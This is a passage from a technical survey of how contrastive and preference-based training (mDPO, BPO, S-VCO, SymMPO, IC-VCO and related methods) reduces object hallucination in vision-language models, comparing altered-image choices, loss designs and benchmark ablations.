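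The two terms may work so well together because the anchor penalizes making the preferred response less likely under both images, which is how model B satisfied the conditional preference loss in the earlier example. Wang and colleagues did not publish the probabilities needed to confirm this explanation of the ablation results.

Adding more anchors did not help. One variant also pushed the rejected response below its probability under the reference model, which changed little (CHAIR$_s$ was 29.3%). A further variant also pushed down the preferred response's probability under the cropped image, again to below the reference model's, and CHAIR$_s$ rose to 34.7%. Lowering this probability in absolute terms therefore seems to do harm, perhaps because the crop still shows some of what the response describes.

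### Corrupted images as a source of rejected responses

mDPO keeps the response fixed and lowers its probability under the corrupted image. A different group of methods uses the corrupted image only to prepare the data. The model answers a question about the corrupted image, and its answer becomes the rejected response for the true one:

$$y_l \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x')$$

Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss with the true input $x$ for both responses, so the altered input $x'$ is needed only to prepare the data.

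Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, BPO, in *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*. They note that a vision-language model has learned from far more text than images, and argue that its language prior therefore takes over when the image is weak. In one of their examples, the model is shown a bear sitting on a horse and asked to name, in one word, what is on the horse's back. As they add noise to the image, "bear" becomes less likely and words such as "person" and "man" overtake it. In another, they add heavy noise to a photograph of a motorcycle beside a pink door, and the model's description gains benches, birds and an onlooker.

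BPO turns these mistakes into training data:

1. Take images, questions and good answers from existing datasets. Pi and colleagues used about 168,000 examples from three sources, including detailed captions that GPT-4V had written.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the image's features, the numbers that the image encoder passes to the language model, and have the model answer from them. This gives one set of rejected responses.
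3. Ask the model's language component to rewrite good answers with plausible errors in the objects, their attributes or their number. This gives a second set.
4. Train with DPO on the original, clean images, preferring the dataset's answer.

BPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the general test MM-Vet from 31.7 to 36.8 and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 36.8 to 41.4. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 45.9% to 31.9% for the 7B model and from 45.2% to 27.3% for the 13B model.

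Supervised fine-tuning on the good answers alone raised the two MM-Vet scores to 33.3 and 38.3, about a third of BPO's gain. To test whether the noise matters, Pi and colleagues had the 7B model answer from the clean image and used those answers as the rejected ones. This gave a score of 32.4, compared with 34.3 when the rejected answers came from noised images. The noise therefore added only 1.9 points on a general test, and the comparison does not include a hallucination score.

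Many of BPO's preferred answers come from GPT-4V and the rejected ones from LLaVA, so a model can often tell them apart by style, without using the image. The rewritten answers from step 3 reduce this problem because they keep the original wording apart from the inserted errors. Pi and colleagues found that preferred responses stayed about as likely throughout training while rejected ones became less likely, so BPO mostly avoided the fall in the probability of preferred responses that often accompanies DPO.

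Another difficulty is that an answer given without the evidence can still be right. In an example from *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a model that can't see the image assumes that a bear is brown. Using "brown" as the rejected response helps if the photograph shows a polar bear, but if the bear is brown, it penalises the correct answer.

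Their method, NaPO, produces two extra rejected responses for each example. The model gives one with the image masked, which tends to follow the prior, and the other with the text masked, which tends to list irrelevant details of the picture. To limit the damage from mislabelled pairs, NaPO replaces the DPO loss for these responses with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1 - \sigma(u)^q}{q}$$

where $u$ is DPO's margin between the two responses and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the DPO loss. Differentiating it shows that each pair's weight in the update is $\sigma(u)^q$ times its weight in DPO. If the model strongly disagrees with a pair's label, so that $\sigma(u) = 0.2$, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.8, while NaPO with $q = 1$ gives it only 0.16. Such a pair may be mislabelled, but it may also be one from which the model has most to learn. Zhang and colleagues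 therefore adjust $q$ during training, using values closer to DPO when the average margin is large. In a sample of 100 responses that they labelled by hand, the mislabelled pairs generally had smaller margins.

On VLind-Bench, a test of reliance on language priors, the reported improvements for LLaVA-1.5-7B are roughly 19% over DPO on the original data. The model is also reported to hallucinate less.

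### Refinements of the image comparison

The conditional preference loss reappears in several later methods, which change the corrupted image, the other losses or the origin of the responses.

Jiang and colleagues' MFPO corrupts only the parts of the image that the preferred response describes. An algorithm similar to Google's PageRank picks out the most important words in the response, a segmentation model finds the matching regions, and MFPO adds noise there. If the segmentation model finds no matching region, MFPO adds noise to the whole image. In manual checks of 100 examples, 86% of the chosen phrases named important objects, and the segmentation model found the right region more than 90% of the time. Training combines the comparison of original and corrupted images with DPO and a term similar to mDPO's anchor. It starts with examples on which the model is confident and moves to those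 on which it is uncertain.

With LLaVA-1.5-7B, MFPO reached a CHAIR$_s$ of 13.4% on Object HalBench, while mDPO trained on the same human-corrected responses reached 29.3%. Without its image loss, MFPO still scored 21.9%, better than the complete mDPO, so much of the difference comes from other parts of the method. With noise over the whole image instead of selected regions, MFPO scored 21.7%, so that version of the image loss added almost nothing. MFPO also raised LLaVA's score on false premises from 1.08 to 3.67.

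*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu et al., 2025) keeps the image comparison, using a noised copy of the original as the corrupted image, and adds finer comparisons between responses. Its training data pair hallucinated descriptions with human corrections. A segment-level loss, modelled on RLHF-V's weighting, gives extra weight to the passages that differ between the two versions. A token-level term measures how far the model has moved from the reference model at each token of the two responses.

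For LLaVA-1.6-7B, CHAIR$_s$ on Object HalBench was 14.1% before training, 11.0% with DPO and 4.9% with CHiP. For Muffin, an older model with 13 billion parameters, the figures were 21.5%, 13.1% and 6.2%. Adding just the image loss to DPO lowered LLaVA's rate only from 11.0% to 9.8%, or by about four descriptions in 300. Adding just the finer text losses lowered it to 9.2%. CHiP uses both, and only this combination brought the rate below 5%. The benefit is harder to see outside image descriptions. Experts who compared CHiP with DPO on MMHalBench found the two equally good on 63.5% of the questions.

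Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, use missing images for a further purpose, which is to choose the preference pairs. IRIS begins with supervised fine-tuning on 5,700 human-corrected responses. The model then writes five responses to each prompt and scores them itself. Let $r_{\text{image}}$ be the change in a response's log-probability per token from the previous version of the model to the current one, with the image present, and $r_{\text{text}}$ the same change with the image absent. The score is

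$$S = r_{\text{image}} - \gamma \max(0,\; r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}}), \qquad \gamma = 0.7$$

Suppose one response has a reward of 0.10 with the image and 0.30 without it, and another has 0.08 and 0.02. The first scores 0.10 − 0.7 × 0.20 = −0.04 and the second scores 0.08, so the second ranks higher although its reward with the image is slightly lower. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Training then uses the same three losses as mDPO, with a noised image, and the cycle runs twice.

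Li and colleagues interpret a positive $r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}}$ as a sign that the prior supports a response more strongly than the image does. Rearranging the terms gives a slightly different meaning, because the difference equals how much the response's input contrast per token has fallen since the previous version of the model, with a missing image as the altered input. The penalty therefore applies to responses that have recently become less dependent on the image, even if their contrast is still high.

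Choosing pairs by the full score rather than by $r_{\text{image}}$ alone improved the results, giving a CHAIR$_s$ of 8.6% instead of 14.1% after two cycles. IRIS needs no outside judge during preference training, but it depends on human feedback. It uses that feedback in the initial fine-tuning, and it replaces the preferred response with the human-corrected one when its filters suspect a bad pair.

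Li and colleagues also compiled results for other methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. POVID, like BPO, uses noised images to obtain rejected responses, and V-DPO is a "vision-guided" variant of DPO. RLAIF-V instead has a larger model check the claims in responses one at a time. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) introduced OPA-DPO in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. It has GPT-4V correct the model's own responses and makes sure that the model could plausibly have written the corrected versions.

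| | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench CHAIR$_s$ | MMHalBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40.4% | 50.1% | 54.7% | 2.18 |
| POVID | 34.3% | 51.3% | 50.7% | 2.08 |
| V-DPO | 30.8% | 49.1% | – | – |
| mDPO | 24.5% | 52.4% | 35.7% | 2.39 |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2% | 50.4% | 16.0% | 3.00 |
| OPA-DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% | 2.83 |
| IRIS | 11.3% | 51.1% | 8.7% | 2.42 |

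The methods differ in their data as well as their losses, so the table cannot isolate the effect of corrupted images. RLAIF-V, which has the best MMHalBench score, shows that careful selection of responses can also greatly reduce hallucination. Yang and colleagues argue that the crucial factor is whether the training responses resemble the model's own, and the IRIS results support this view. After the initial fine-tuning, two rounds on fixed human-corrected pairs lowered CHAIR$_s$ to 17.3%, while two rounds on the model's own responses lowered it to 8.6%. The fine-tuning had already reduced it to 24.0%, which accounted for more than half of the total improvement.

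The ablations give a fairer measure of the image comparison, because each keeps the model, the data and the other losses the same:

| | Model | CHAIR$_s$ without the image loss | CHAIR$_s$ with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | Bunny-3B | 40.3% | 27.0% |
| MFPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.9% | 13.4% |
| CHiP | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 9.2% | 4.9% |
| IRIS | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19.3% | 8.7% |

In all four studies, the image loss cut the rate of hallucinated descriptions by between a third and a little over half. This agreement matters more than any single figure, but the studies overlap in data and method. MFPO, CHiP and IRIS all drew on RLHF-V, a dataset of human-corrected responses, and corrupted images with noise. Only mDPO used different data and cropped the images. Even so, these ablations are the best evidence that comparing images adds a benefit beyond that of good response pairs alone.

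### Fewer inventions or fewer statements

A model can also lower these rates by mentioning fewer objects, so the next table shows two AMBER measures: the CHAIR rate, which is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and coverage, which is the share of objects in the image that the model mentions.

| | Invented share of mentions, before → after | Coverage, before → after |
|---|---|---|
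| mDPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.4% → 4.4% | 51.8% → 52.4% |
| MFPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8% → 4.1% | 51.0% → 55.7% |
| IRIS, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.8% → 2.4% | 50.1% → 51.1% |
| mDPO, Bunny-3B | 9.8% → 4.9% | 75.6% → 67.4% |
| MFPO, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 9.1% → 3.1% | 61.7% → 58.8% |
| CHiP, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 8.3% → 3.7% | 61.0% → 57.8% |
| CHiP, Muffin-13B | 8.0% → 4.4% | 48.3% → 45.3% |

On LLaVA-1.5, hallucinations fell while coverage held steady or rose, so the model can't have reduced hallucinations just by saying less. The 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern with MFPO and IRIS. Coverage fell on the other three models.

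These figures allow a rough estimate of how many correct mentions were lost along with the inventions, assuming that each mentioned object is either real or invented and counts once. For every 100 real objects in the pictures, Bunny originally named about 76 and invented 8. After mDPO, it named 67 and invented between 3 and 4. Training thus removed nearly 5 inventions and about 8 correct mentions. Over a third of the dropped objects were invented, compared with the tenth expected if Bunny had dropped objects at random, so it became more selective as well as more cautious. Wang and colleagues call the loss of coverage minor, which is generous given that training removed more correct mentions than inventions. The trade was better for CHiP on LLaVA-1.6, which removed about 3 inventions and 3 correct mentions.

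Coverage counts only objects, so it can miss other losses, but tests of general ability are mostly reassuring. CHiP raised LLaVA-1.6's scores on five of six general benchmarks, with changes across the six ranging from −0.8 to +1.3 points. MFPO improved LLaVA-1.5's conversation and description scores on LLaVA-Bench, which tests open-ended answers about images.

IRIS shows that preference training can weaken a model's reasoning in ways that hallucination benchmarks alone would not reveal. After two cycles, the 7B model's overall score on LLaVA-Bench was 56.4%, slightly above the original 55.7%, but its score on questions that require complex reasoning had fallen from 64.8% to 57.5%. Without the anchor term, the overall score was 52.3% and the reasoning score 48.5%, although the AMBER hallucination rate was slightly lower than with the anchor. A third cycle reduced the overall score to 53.2%,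 and the 13B model declined in the same way.

### Small models from 2023 and 2024

Every result above comes from a model of 3 to 13 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024. Even IRIS, published in February 2026, used LLaVA-1.5. Sharing a base model makes new methods easier to compare with old ones, but large improvements are also easier to achieve on LLaVA-1.5, because it starts with a high error rate that simple training can reduce. The 7B version invents an object in about half of its descriptions on Object HalBench, and supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand corrected responses removes much of the problem.

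LLaVA-1.6 is a better base model and started with a much lower rate of 14.1%. This left CHiP less to remove, but its reduction of about 9 percentage points was still 65% of the starting rate. The proportional benefit therefore persisted in a better model, although the test is limited because it covers only the short step from one LLaVA version to the next.

It is much less certain that these results apply to current models. Work on the method has continued, for example in *HII-DPO* (2026), which uses counterfactual images designed to induce hallucinations. Current open models also still make errors, since they sometimes followed their priors in Vankadaru and DuTell's test. But they can already describe a picture without inventing objects such as a bench, and their remaining errors may have different causes from the errors that training with cropped or noised photographs removed from LLaVA-1.5.

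## Choosing the altered image and pairing it with its own answer

The image comparison in mDPO needs an altered image that supports the preferred response less well than the true image does. If the preferred response is "The banana is green", a black rectangle meets this requirement, but a model can distinguish it from a photograph without detecting a banana. A photograph with one corner cropped off may still show the green banana, in which case the conditional preference loss lowers the probability of a true description.

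The loss formula shows why a model learns little from an easy altered image. Suppose the response has 100 tokens and $\beta = 0.1$. If the model learns to lower each token's log-probability by 0.5 whenever the image is black, the margin is $0.1 \times 50 = 5$. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.007, and the pair's weight in each update falls from 0.5 to 0.007. The model then learns almost nothing more from this pair, although it may read ordinary photographs exactly as it did before.

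### How different the altered image should be

Wang and colleagues tried four kinds of altered image when they trained Bunny-3B with mDPO: two ranges of cropping, unrelated images, and a standard set of random changes that image researchers use to make several views of one picture. They concluded that unrelated images are too easy to tell apart from the originals, and that the standard changes may not make the picture clearly worse.

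Two later methods allow similar comparisons on LLaVA-1.5-7B. For IRIS, Li and colleagues compared black, unrelated, cropped and noised images. In *PEA-DPO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the most informative part of each image. They made 30 versions of the image, each with a random 9% masked, and kept the one least similar to the original according to the image encoder CLIP.

| Altered image | mDPO: Object HalBench CHAIR$_s$ | IRIS: AMBER hallucination rate | PEA-DPO: AMBER hallucination rate | PEA-DPO: MMHalBench score |
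|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated image | 40.7% | 21.6% | – | – |
| Black | – | 19.3% | 12.3% | 2.90 |
| Crop | 27.0% (0–20%), 33.7% (20–50%) | 15.7% | 11.3% | 2.69 |
| Standard random changes | 32.3% | – | – | – |
| Noise | – | 11.3% | – | – |
| Rotation | – | – | 12.5% | 2.47 |
| 30% of blocks masked | – | – | 14.1% | 2.64 |
| Most informative 9% masked | – | – | 10.3% | 3.03 |

Unrelated images did worst wherever researchers tested them on their own. In mDPO, they gave a CHAIR$_s$ of 40.7%, no better than the 40.3% that Bunny reached without any image comparison. But they raised Bunny's MMHalBench score from 2.36 to 2.81, so even an easy comparison can help with some questions. The smaller of the two crop ranges worked better, but because it is unclear what the percentages mean, this does not show whether milder or heavier damage is preferable.

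The evidence against black images is weaker. They did poorly in IRIS, but in PEA-DPO they beat cropping on MMHalBench and lost to it on AMBER. Feng and colleagues' own masks did best on both tests, which suggests that removing the right part matters more than removing a large part. Their trained model also mentioned fewer of the objects in AMBER's pictures (46.7%, down from 51.0%), so its low hallucination rate comes partly from describing less.

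Liu and colleagues compared five kinds of image for both mDPO and their own method, SymMPO:

- black images
- crops with half the original width and height
- images with Gaussian noise
- synthetic images, which a generator drew from LLaVA's caption of the original
- similar images, meaning the photograph in the dataset that CLIP rates as closest to the original

Similar, noisy and synthetic images worked better than black or cropped ones. SymMPO beat mDPO with every kind except black images. That exception is unsurprising because SymMPO needs a sensible answer to the altered image, and a black image has none.

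The amount of noise matters too. *MCM-DPO* (2025), which trains models to write alternative text for images, reports the best results at 700 noise steps and worse results with more or fewer. IRIS used 500 steps. The type of alteration made little difference in *MCM-DPO*, where the CIDEr score was 208.0 with noise, 205.2 with crops and 200.4 with black images.

Partly damaging the image usually works better than replacing it with an unrelated one, but the best kind of damage varies with the method and the test. No single kind is likely to suit every question. For example, a crop that removes a banana is useful as the altered image when the question is about the banana's colour, but not when it is about the table beneath it.

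### Several altered images at once

One altered image can teach the model to notice only one kind of mismatch. Li and colleagues address this in MISP-DPO, the method whose loss ranks the true image above several altered ones. They take the altered images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and choose them as follows:

1. Use CLIP to turn each combination of image and prompt into a vector, and subtract each candidate's vector from the true image's.
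2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from a few active units, on these differences.
3. Give a high score to candidates whose difference activates the units strongly or is hard to reconstruct.
4. Choose a high-scoring candidate, then add others that score well and differ from those already chosen, until there are three.

The next table shows the percentage of MMHalBench answers that contain a hallucination after training on RLHF-V, the dataset of human-corrected responses. Qwen2.5-VL is a newer and stronger family of open models than LLaVA-1.5.

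| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.0 | 22.3 | 18.1 |
| DPO | 37.5 | 18.8 | 11.5 |
| mDPO | 49.8 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| Three random images | 36.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Three selected images | 32.3 | 13.5 | 11.5 |

Careful selection beat random choice on all three models, so the number of images alone does not explain the gain. But it beat DPO, which compares no images, by about five answers out of 96 on each of the two weaker models and showed no benefit on the strongest. Averaged over all the tests in the study, DPO also beat mDPO on every model. Li and colleagues ran mDPO with its original settings, including a $\beta$ of 0.1 where their own method used 0.5, so this is not a clean comparison of the two losses.

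Using the three most similar images instead of the selected ones raised the hallucination rate of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 13.5% to 19.8%. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who had good results with similar images. One likely reason is that MISP-DPO always treats the response as wrong for the altered images, but it may still be right for a very similar photograph. Using more than three images did not help further, and using five lowered the score on HallusionBench, a test made up of misleading questions about images.

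### Recognizing damage instead of reading the picture

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to cropped and noised images in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*. The altered image always looks damaged and the true one never does, so a model can learn to reject damaged images without checking any detail against the response.

A model could answer every normal photograph exactly as the reference model does, but reply "The image is unclear" whenever it detects noise. Its conditional preference loss would be close to zero, because the preferred response would be very unlikely under the noised image. The anchor term would not penalize the model either, because its behavior under the true image would be unchanged. The model would still hallucinate on normal photographs as often as the reference model does.

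The gains from cropped and noised images in the previous section show that real training does not end up entirely in this state. But part of what the model learns may still be how to detect damage, and we cannot tell from the loss how much.

When training compares responses, the model can take a different shortcut and learn which response to favour regardless of the picture. This happened in *To See or To Please* (2026), which used ordinary DPO on 3,087 pairs, with the model's answer to the full image as the preferred response and its answer to a blank image as the rejected one. Accuracy barely changed, from 72.1% to 71.1%, but the "blind shortcut rate", which measures how often the model reaches its answer without using the image, rose from 45.8% to 99.7%.

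A model can still pick the right response without using the image when the wrong one differs in just one detail, if that detail makes it implausible. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, tested six models on 500 questions about how objects in a photograph relate to each other. The wrong options included statements such as that the pants are wearing the man. The models still chose the right statement 66 to 95% of the time when a plain grey image replaced the photograph. With one of the two prompts, all six were more accurate with the grey image than with the real one.

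Wu and colleagues also measured how the image affects the probability of a caption before any training. They took 1,000 image pairs from CounterCurate, a collection in which the two images in each pair differ in one respect, such as showing a dog instead of a cat. For each pair, they computed the perplexity of a caption that fits only one of the images. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means the text is more likely. On average, the caption was most likely with no image and least likely with the matching image, even though the matching image should make it most likely.

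Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model neglects the image, but a model that ignored the image completely would give the caption the same perplexity in all three cases. The images did affect the probabilities, but in the wrong direction. Format may explain part of this, since a model trained to converse about pictures may give a short caption a lower probability when an image is present. Format would not explain why the caption had higher perplexity with the matching image than with the contradictory one. Image style might explain that, because software generated most of the contrasting images in such collections, and a simple generated scene may make a plain caption more probable. Scoring both captions under both images would cancel out any overall advantage that one image or one caption has.

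### A loss that runs both ways

The same idea works as a training method. Let $i$ and $i'$ be two images that differ in one detail, such as a yellow banana and a green one, and let $y$ and $y'$ be their correct answers to the same question. Each image serves as the altered version of the other, and, as in supervised training on minimal pairs, no answer is correct for both images.

To see what this prevents, write $s(i, y) = \beta \log \rho_\theta(i, y)$ for the implicit reward, leaving out the question. Suppose training has given the model only two habits, a general preference $a(i)$ for certain images and a general preference $b(y)$ for certain responses:

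$$s(i, y) = a(i) + b(y)$$

Such a model has learned nothing about which response belongs to which image. It can still lower the ordinary DPO loss, whose margin is $b(y) - b(y')$, by favouring responses of a certain kind. The conditional preference loss has a margin of $a(i) - a(i')$, which the model can increase by favouring undamaged images. mDPO adds the two losses, and a model that does both can lower both.

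If the comparison also runs in the other direction, every margin that a habit enlarges has a counterpart that shrinks by the same amount. For a margin of $m$, the two losses add up to

$$-\log \sigma(m) - \log \sigma(-m)$$

This sum has a minimum of 1.386 at $m = 0$. A habit that produces a margin of 1 raises it to 1.627. The model can get below 1.386 only by learning something about how the images and responses go together.

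S-VCO, the method of Wu and colleagues, compares images while holding the response fixed. It uses a third condition, no image at all, which is written here as $\varnothing$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(i, y) = -\log \sigma\big(s(i, y) - s(\varnothing, y)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(i', y) = -\log \sigma\big(s(\varnothing, y) - s(i', y)\big)$$

The first term rewards the model when the matching image makes the response more likely than no image does. The second rewards it when the contradictory image makes the response less likely than no image does. S-VCO applies both terms to both responses:

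$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-VCO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(i, y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(i', y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(i', y') + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(i, y')$$

SymMPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, holds the image fixed and compares the responses. Its two margins are

$$M = s(i, y) - s(i, y') \qquad \text{and} \qquad M' = s(i', y') - s(i', y)$$

and its pairwise loss is DPO applied once to each image:

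$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(M) - \log \sigma(M')$$

This form avoids the partition-function objection, which still applies to S-VCO. SymMPO also penalizes the squared difference between $M$ and $M'$, on the reasoning that two similar images should separate their answers about equally well. It adds an anchor term for each image with its own answer and an ordinary DPO loss on a separate pair of good and bad responses to the original image.

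Adding up the four margins in S-VCO gives $s(i, y) - s(i', y) - s(i, y') + s(i', y')$, which is also $M + M'$. Both methods therefore reward the same quantity, which is how much more the change from $i'$ to $i$ helps $y$ than $y'$. They differ in how they divide this quantity into separate comparisons, and S-VCO has no anchor to keep the correct responses likely.

With both losses, a model can still exploit traces of editing, as it can in supervised training. If $i'$ is always an edited picture and $y'$ always names the less usual colour, the model can give the unusual answer whenever a picture looks edited. SymMPO avoids this by pairing real photographs. In S-VCO, protection against this shortcut depends on the quality of the edited images.

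### Where the pairs come from

Wu and colleagues started with about 128,000 image pairs from CounterCurate and FineCops-Ref. The two images in each pair differ in an object, an attribute, the number of objects or a position. Many of the generated images did not show the intended change, so the researchers applied two filters. They required a similarity below 0.5 from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, as a sign that the images visibly differ. They also required a similarity above 0.7 from SigLIP, an encoder of the kind that vision-language models use, so that the pair would be hard for such a model to tell apart. They did not filter pairs made by flipping left and right.

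GPT-4o then wrote a question that both captions could answer and reworded the captions without changing the contrasting detail. The resulting dataset, MVC, has 11,149 pairs. Nearly two-thirds involve a changed object or attribute, and only 919 involve a changed number.

Liu and colleagues' pairs are less exact. Their method finds the nearest photograph in the dataset, and another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, describes it in detail. The model to be trained writes several answers about the photograph, and a language model sorts the claims in those answers by whether they agree with the description. The claims that agree form the preferred answer. In one example, both photographs show people at a dining table, but only one group includes a child. The answers also differ in what they say about the chairs, the bottles and the meal, so the model can often tell the answers apart without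 detecting the child.

*Learning More from Less* (2026) builds its pairs from charts, altering each chart so that the same question has a different answer. It trains with DPO on the answers and the conditional preference loss on the charts. That loss compares the two charts using only the original answer, not the altered chart's answer.

### Separating the data from the loss

Wu and colleagues trained two models with several combinations of data and loss. As an alternative to MVC, they used a sample of about 9,200 ordinary preference pairs from VLFeedback, the data used for mDPO. The table gives the average relative improvement over the untrained model on nine measures from eight benchmarks.

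| Loss and data | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ordinary pairs | +0.8% | −0.1% |
| mDPO, ordinary pairs | +2.3% | +1.9% |
| DPO, MVC | +7.5% | +4.7% |
| mDPO, MVC | +1.4% | +4.7% |
| S-VCO, MVC | +12.2% | +8.6% |
| S-VCO, unfiltered pairs | – | +6.8% |
| S-VCO in one direction, MVC | – | +6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, MVC | – | −2.0% |

Changing only the data improved DPO by 6.7 points on the first model and 4.8 on the second. Changing the loss from DPO to S-VCO then added 4.6 and 3.9. The data mattered somewhat more than the loss, even though DPO has no term that compares images. This makes sense because the two responses in MVC differ mainly in the detail that depends on the image, so there is little difference in style for the model to learn instead.

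mDPO's poor result on LLaVA-1.5 is more likely due to its learning rate than to its loss. Wu and colleagues set this rate to a tenth of that used for the other methods to keep training stable, and the model then hardly changed. Its score rose from 59.3 to 59.4 on one vision benchmark and stayed at 46.4 on a test of reading text in images. mDPO and DPO tied on the second model, where the learning rates were equal.

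S-VCO gained 2.6 points from training in both directions. The one-directional version also trained on only one of the two answers in each pair, so some of this gain may come from having twice as many examples. With the number of pairs held constant, filtering them added 1.8 points.

Supervised fine-tuning on both halves of every pair made the model worse, although minimal pairs had helped in the earlier supervised studies. The score fell most in open-ended conversation, from 74.5 to 70.7. MVC's answers are short, reworded captions. A model that imitates them may learn to answer in that style, whereas S-VCO compares the answers' probabilities without training the model to reproduce their form.

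These averages are less reliable than they appear. MMHalBench contributes two of the nine measures, and its 96 questions account for about two-fifths of S-VCO's total gain on LLaVA-1.5 and more than half on the other model. For each method, Wu and colleagues also saved about twenty versions of the model at regular intervals and reported the one with the highest average improvement on the tests themselves, so all the gains are probably somewhat too high. The study also does not test DPO trained on both images with their own answers, which would show whether S-VCO's advantage comes from comparing images or from using both halves of the pair.

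### Comparisons on the same data

SymMPO's pairwise loss is such a version of DPO. Liu and colleagues trained models with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 image–prompt pairs, using the same settings. They also tested SymMPO with parts removed. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. AMBER accuracy is measured on yes-or-no questions.

| | AMBER accuracy | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench answers with a hallucination | Object HalBench CHAIR$_s$ |
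|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.8% | 2.26 | 56.2% | 56.5% |
| DPO | 71.3% | 2.44 | 49.0% | 12.9% |
| mDPO | 80.6% | 2.71 | 50.0% | 19.9% |
| SymMPO without the pairwise loss | 81.7% | 2.53 | 50.0% | 18.1% |
| SymMPO | 82.6% | 2.89 | 42.7% | 19.5% |

mDPO beat DPO on AMBER and earned a higher score on MMHalBench, but it did not hallucinate less on MMHalBench, and it did clearly worse in the detailed descriptions of Object HalBench. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B showed the same reversal, with a CHAIR$_s$ of 15.4% for DPO, 20.9% for mDPO and 20.4% for SymMPO.

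Liu and colleagues suspect that their data caused the difference, because the automatic descriptions behind the preferred answers are unreliable about fine detail. But DPO used the same kind of description and did best, so unreliable data alone cannot explain it. DPO may also have made the model's descriptions shorter or less complete, which the comparison cannot rule out because it did not measure coverage.

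Without the pairwise loss, SymMPO still had DPO, the anchors and the small penalty on unequal margins, and it reached 81.7% on AMBER. Nearly all of SymMPO's gain over DPO on that test therefore came from something other than the pairwise loss. Most of the deterioration on Object HalBench also appeared without that loss. On MMHalBench, however, the pairwise loss prevented hallucinations in about seven of the 96 answers.

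The anchor may well explain much of the rest. Removing it from SymMPO lowered AMBER accuracy to 79.5% and raised the share of MMHalBench answers with a hallucination to 59.4%, higher than before training. Unlike DPO, mDPO has an anchor, so its lead over DPO on AMBER may come as much from the anchor as from the comparison of images.

*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* provides the broadest comparison on shared data. Its method, IC-VCO, puts both images into one input, tells the model which one to answer about, and compares the two responses. The study trained each method twice, once on a version of Liu and colleagues' data with synthetic altered images, and once with local edits of the original photographs. For each edit, a vision-language model picks a hallucinated detail from the rejected response, and an image editor edits the photograph to make that detail true. The edited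 images were much closer to the originals, with an average CLIP similarity of 94.7, compared with 72.9 for the synthetic ones. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks.

| | Interleave, synthetic | Interleave, edited | OneVision, synthetic | OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.1 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| DPO | 60.3 | 60.4 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| mDPO | 61.6 | 62.0 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
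| S-VCO | 60.8 | 61.4 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| SymMPO | 61.5 | 62.1 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| IC-VCO | 62.8 | 63.4 | 66.3 | 66.8 |

Edited images improved every method on both models, by at most 1.2 points. S-VCO no longer has the large advantage it had in Wu and colleagues' study. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, which both studies used, it trails mDPO and SymMPO. On LLaVA-OneVision with edited images, DPO, mDPO, S-VCO and SymMPO are all within 0.3 points of each other. DPO gained 3.6 points there without comparing images, and the best method that did compare them gained 4.4.

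The anchor may matter here as well. On Interleave, the three methods designed with an anchor (mDPO, SymMPO and IC-VCO) score higher than the two designed without one (DPO and S-VCO). Removing the anchor from IC-VCO lowered its score by 2.2 points, more than the gap between DPO and mDPO.

The averages also mask a drop in accuracy on questions about how objects relate to each other. With edited images, IC-VCO raised Interleave's AMBER accuracy from 80.0% to 82.2% on attributes and from 89.0% to 92.7% on existence, but lowered it from 74.5% to 70.5% on relations. Only 828 of the 19,453 edits changed a relation, so the drop resembles the harm that Joshi and He found when edits left some of the relevant features unchanged. But the small number of relation edits can't fully explain the drop, because S-VCO trained on the same edits and raised accuracy on relations to 79.2%.

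## Reinforcement learning and reward models that compare inputs

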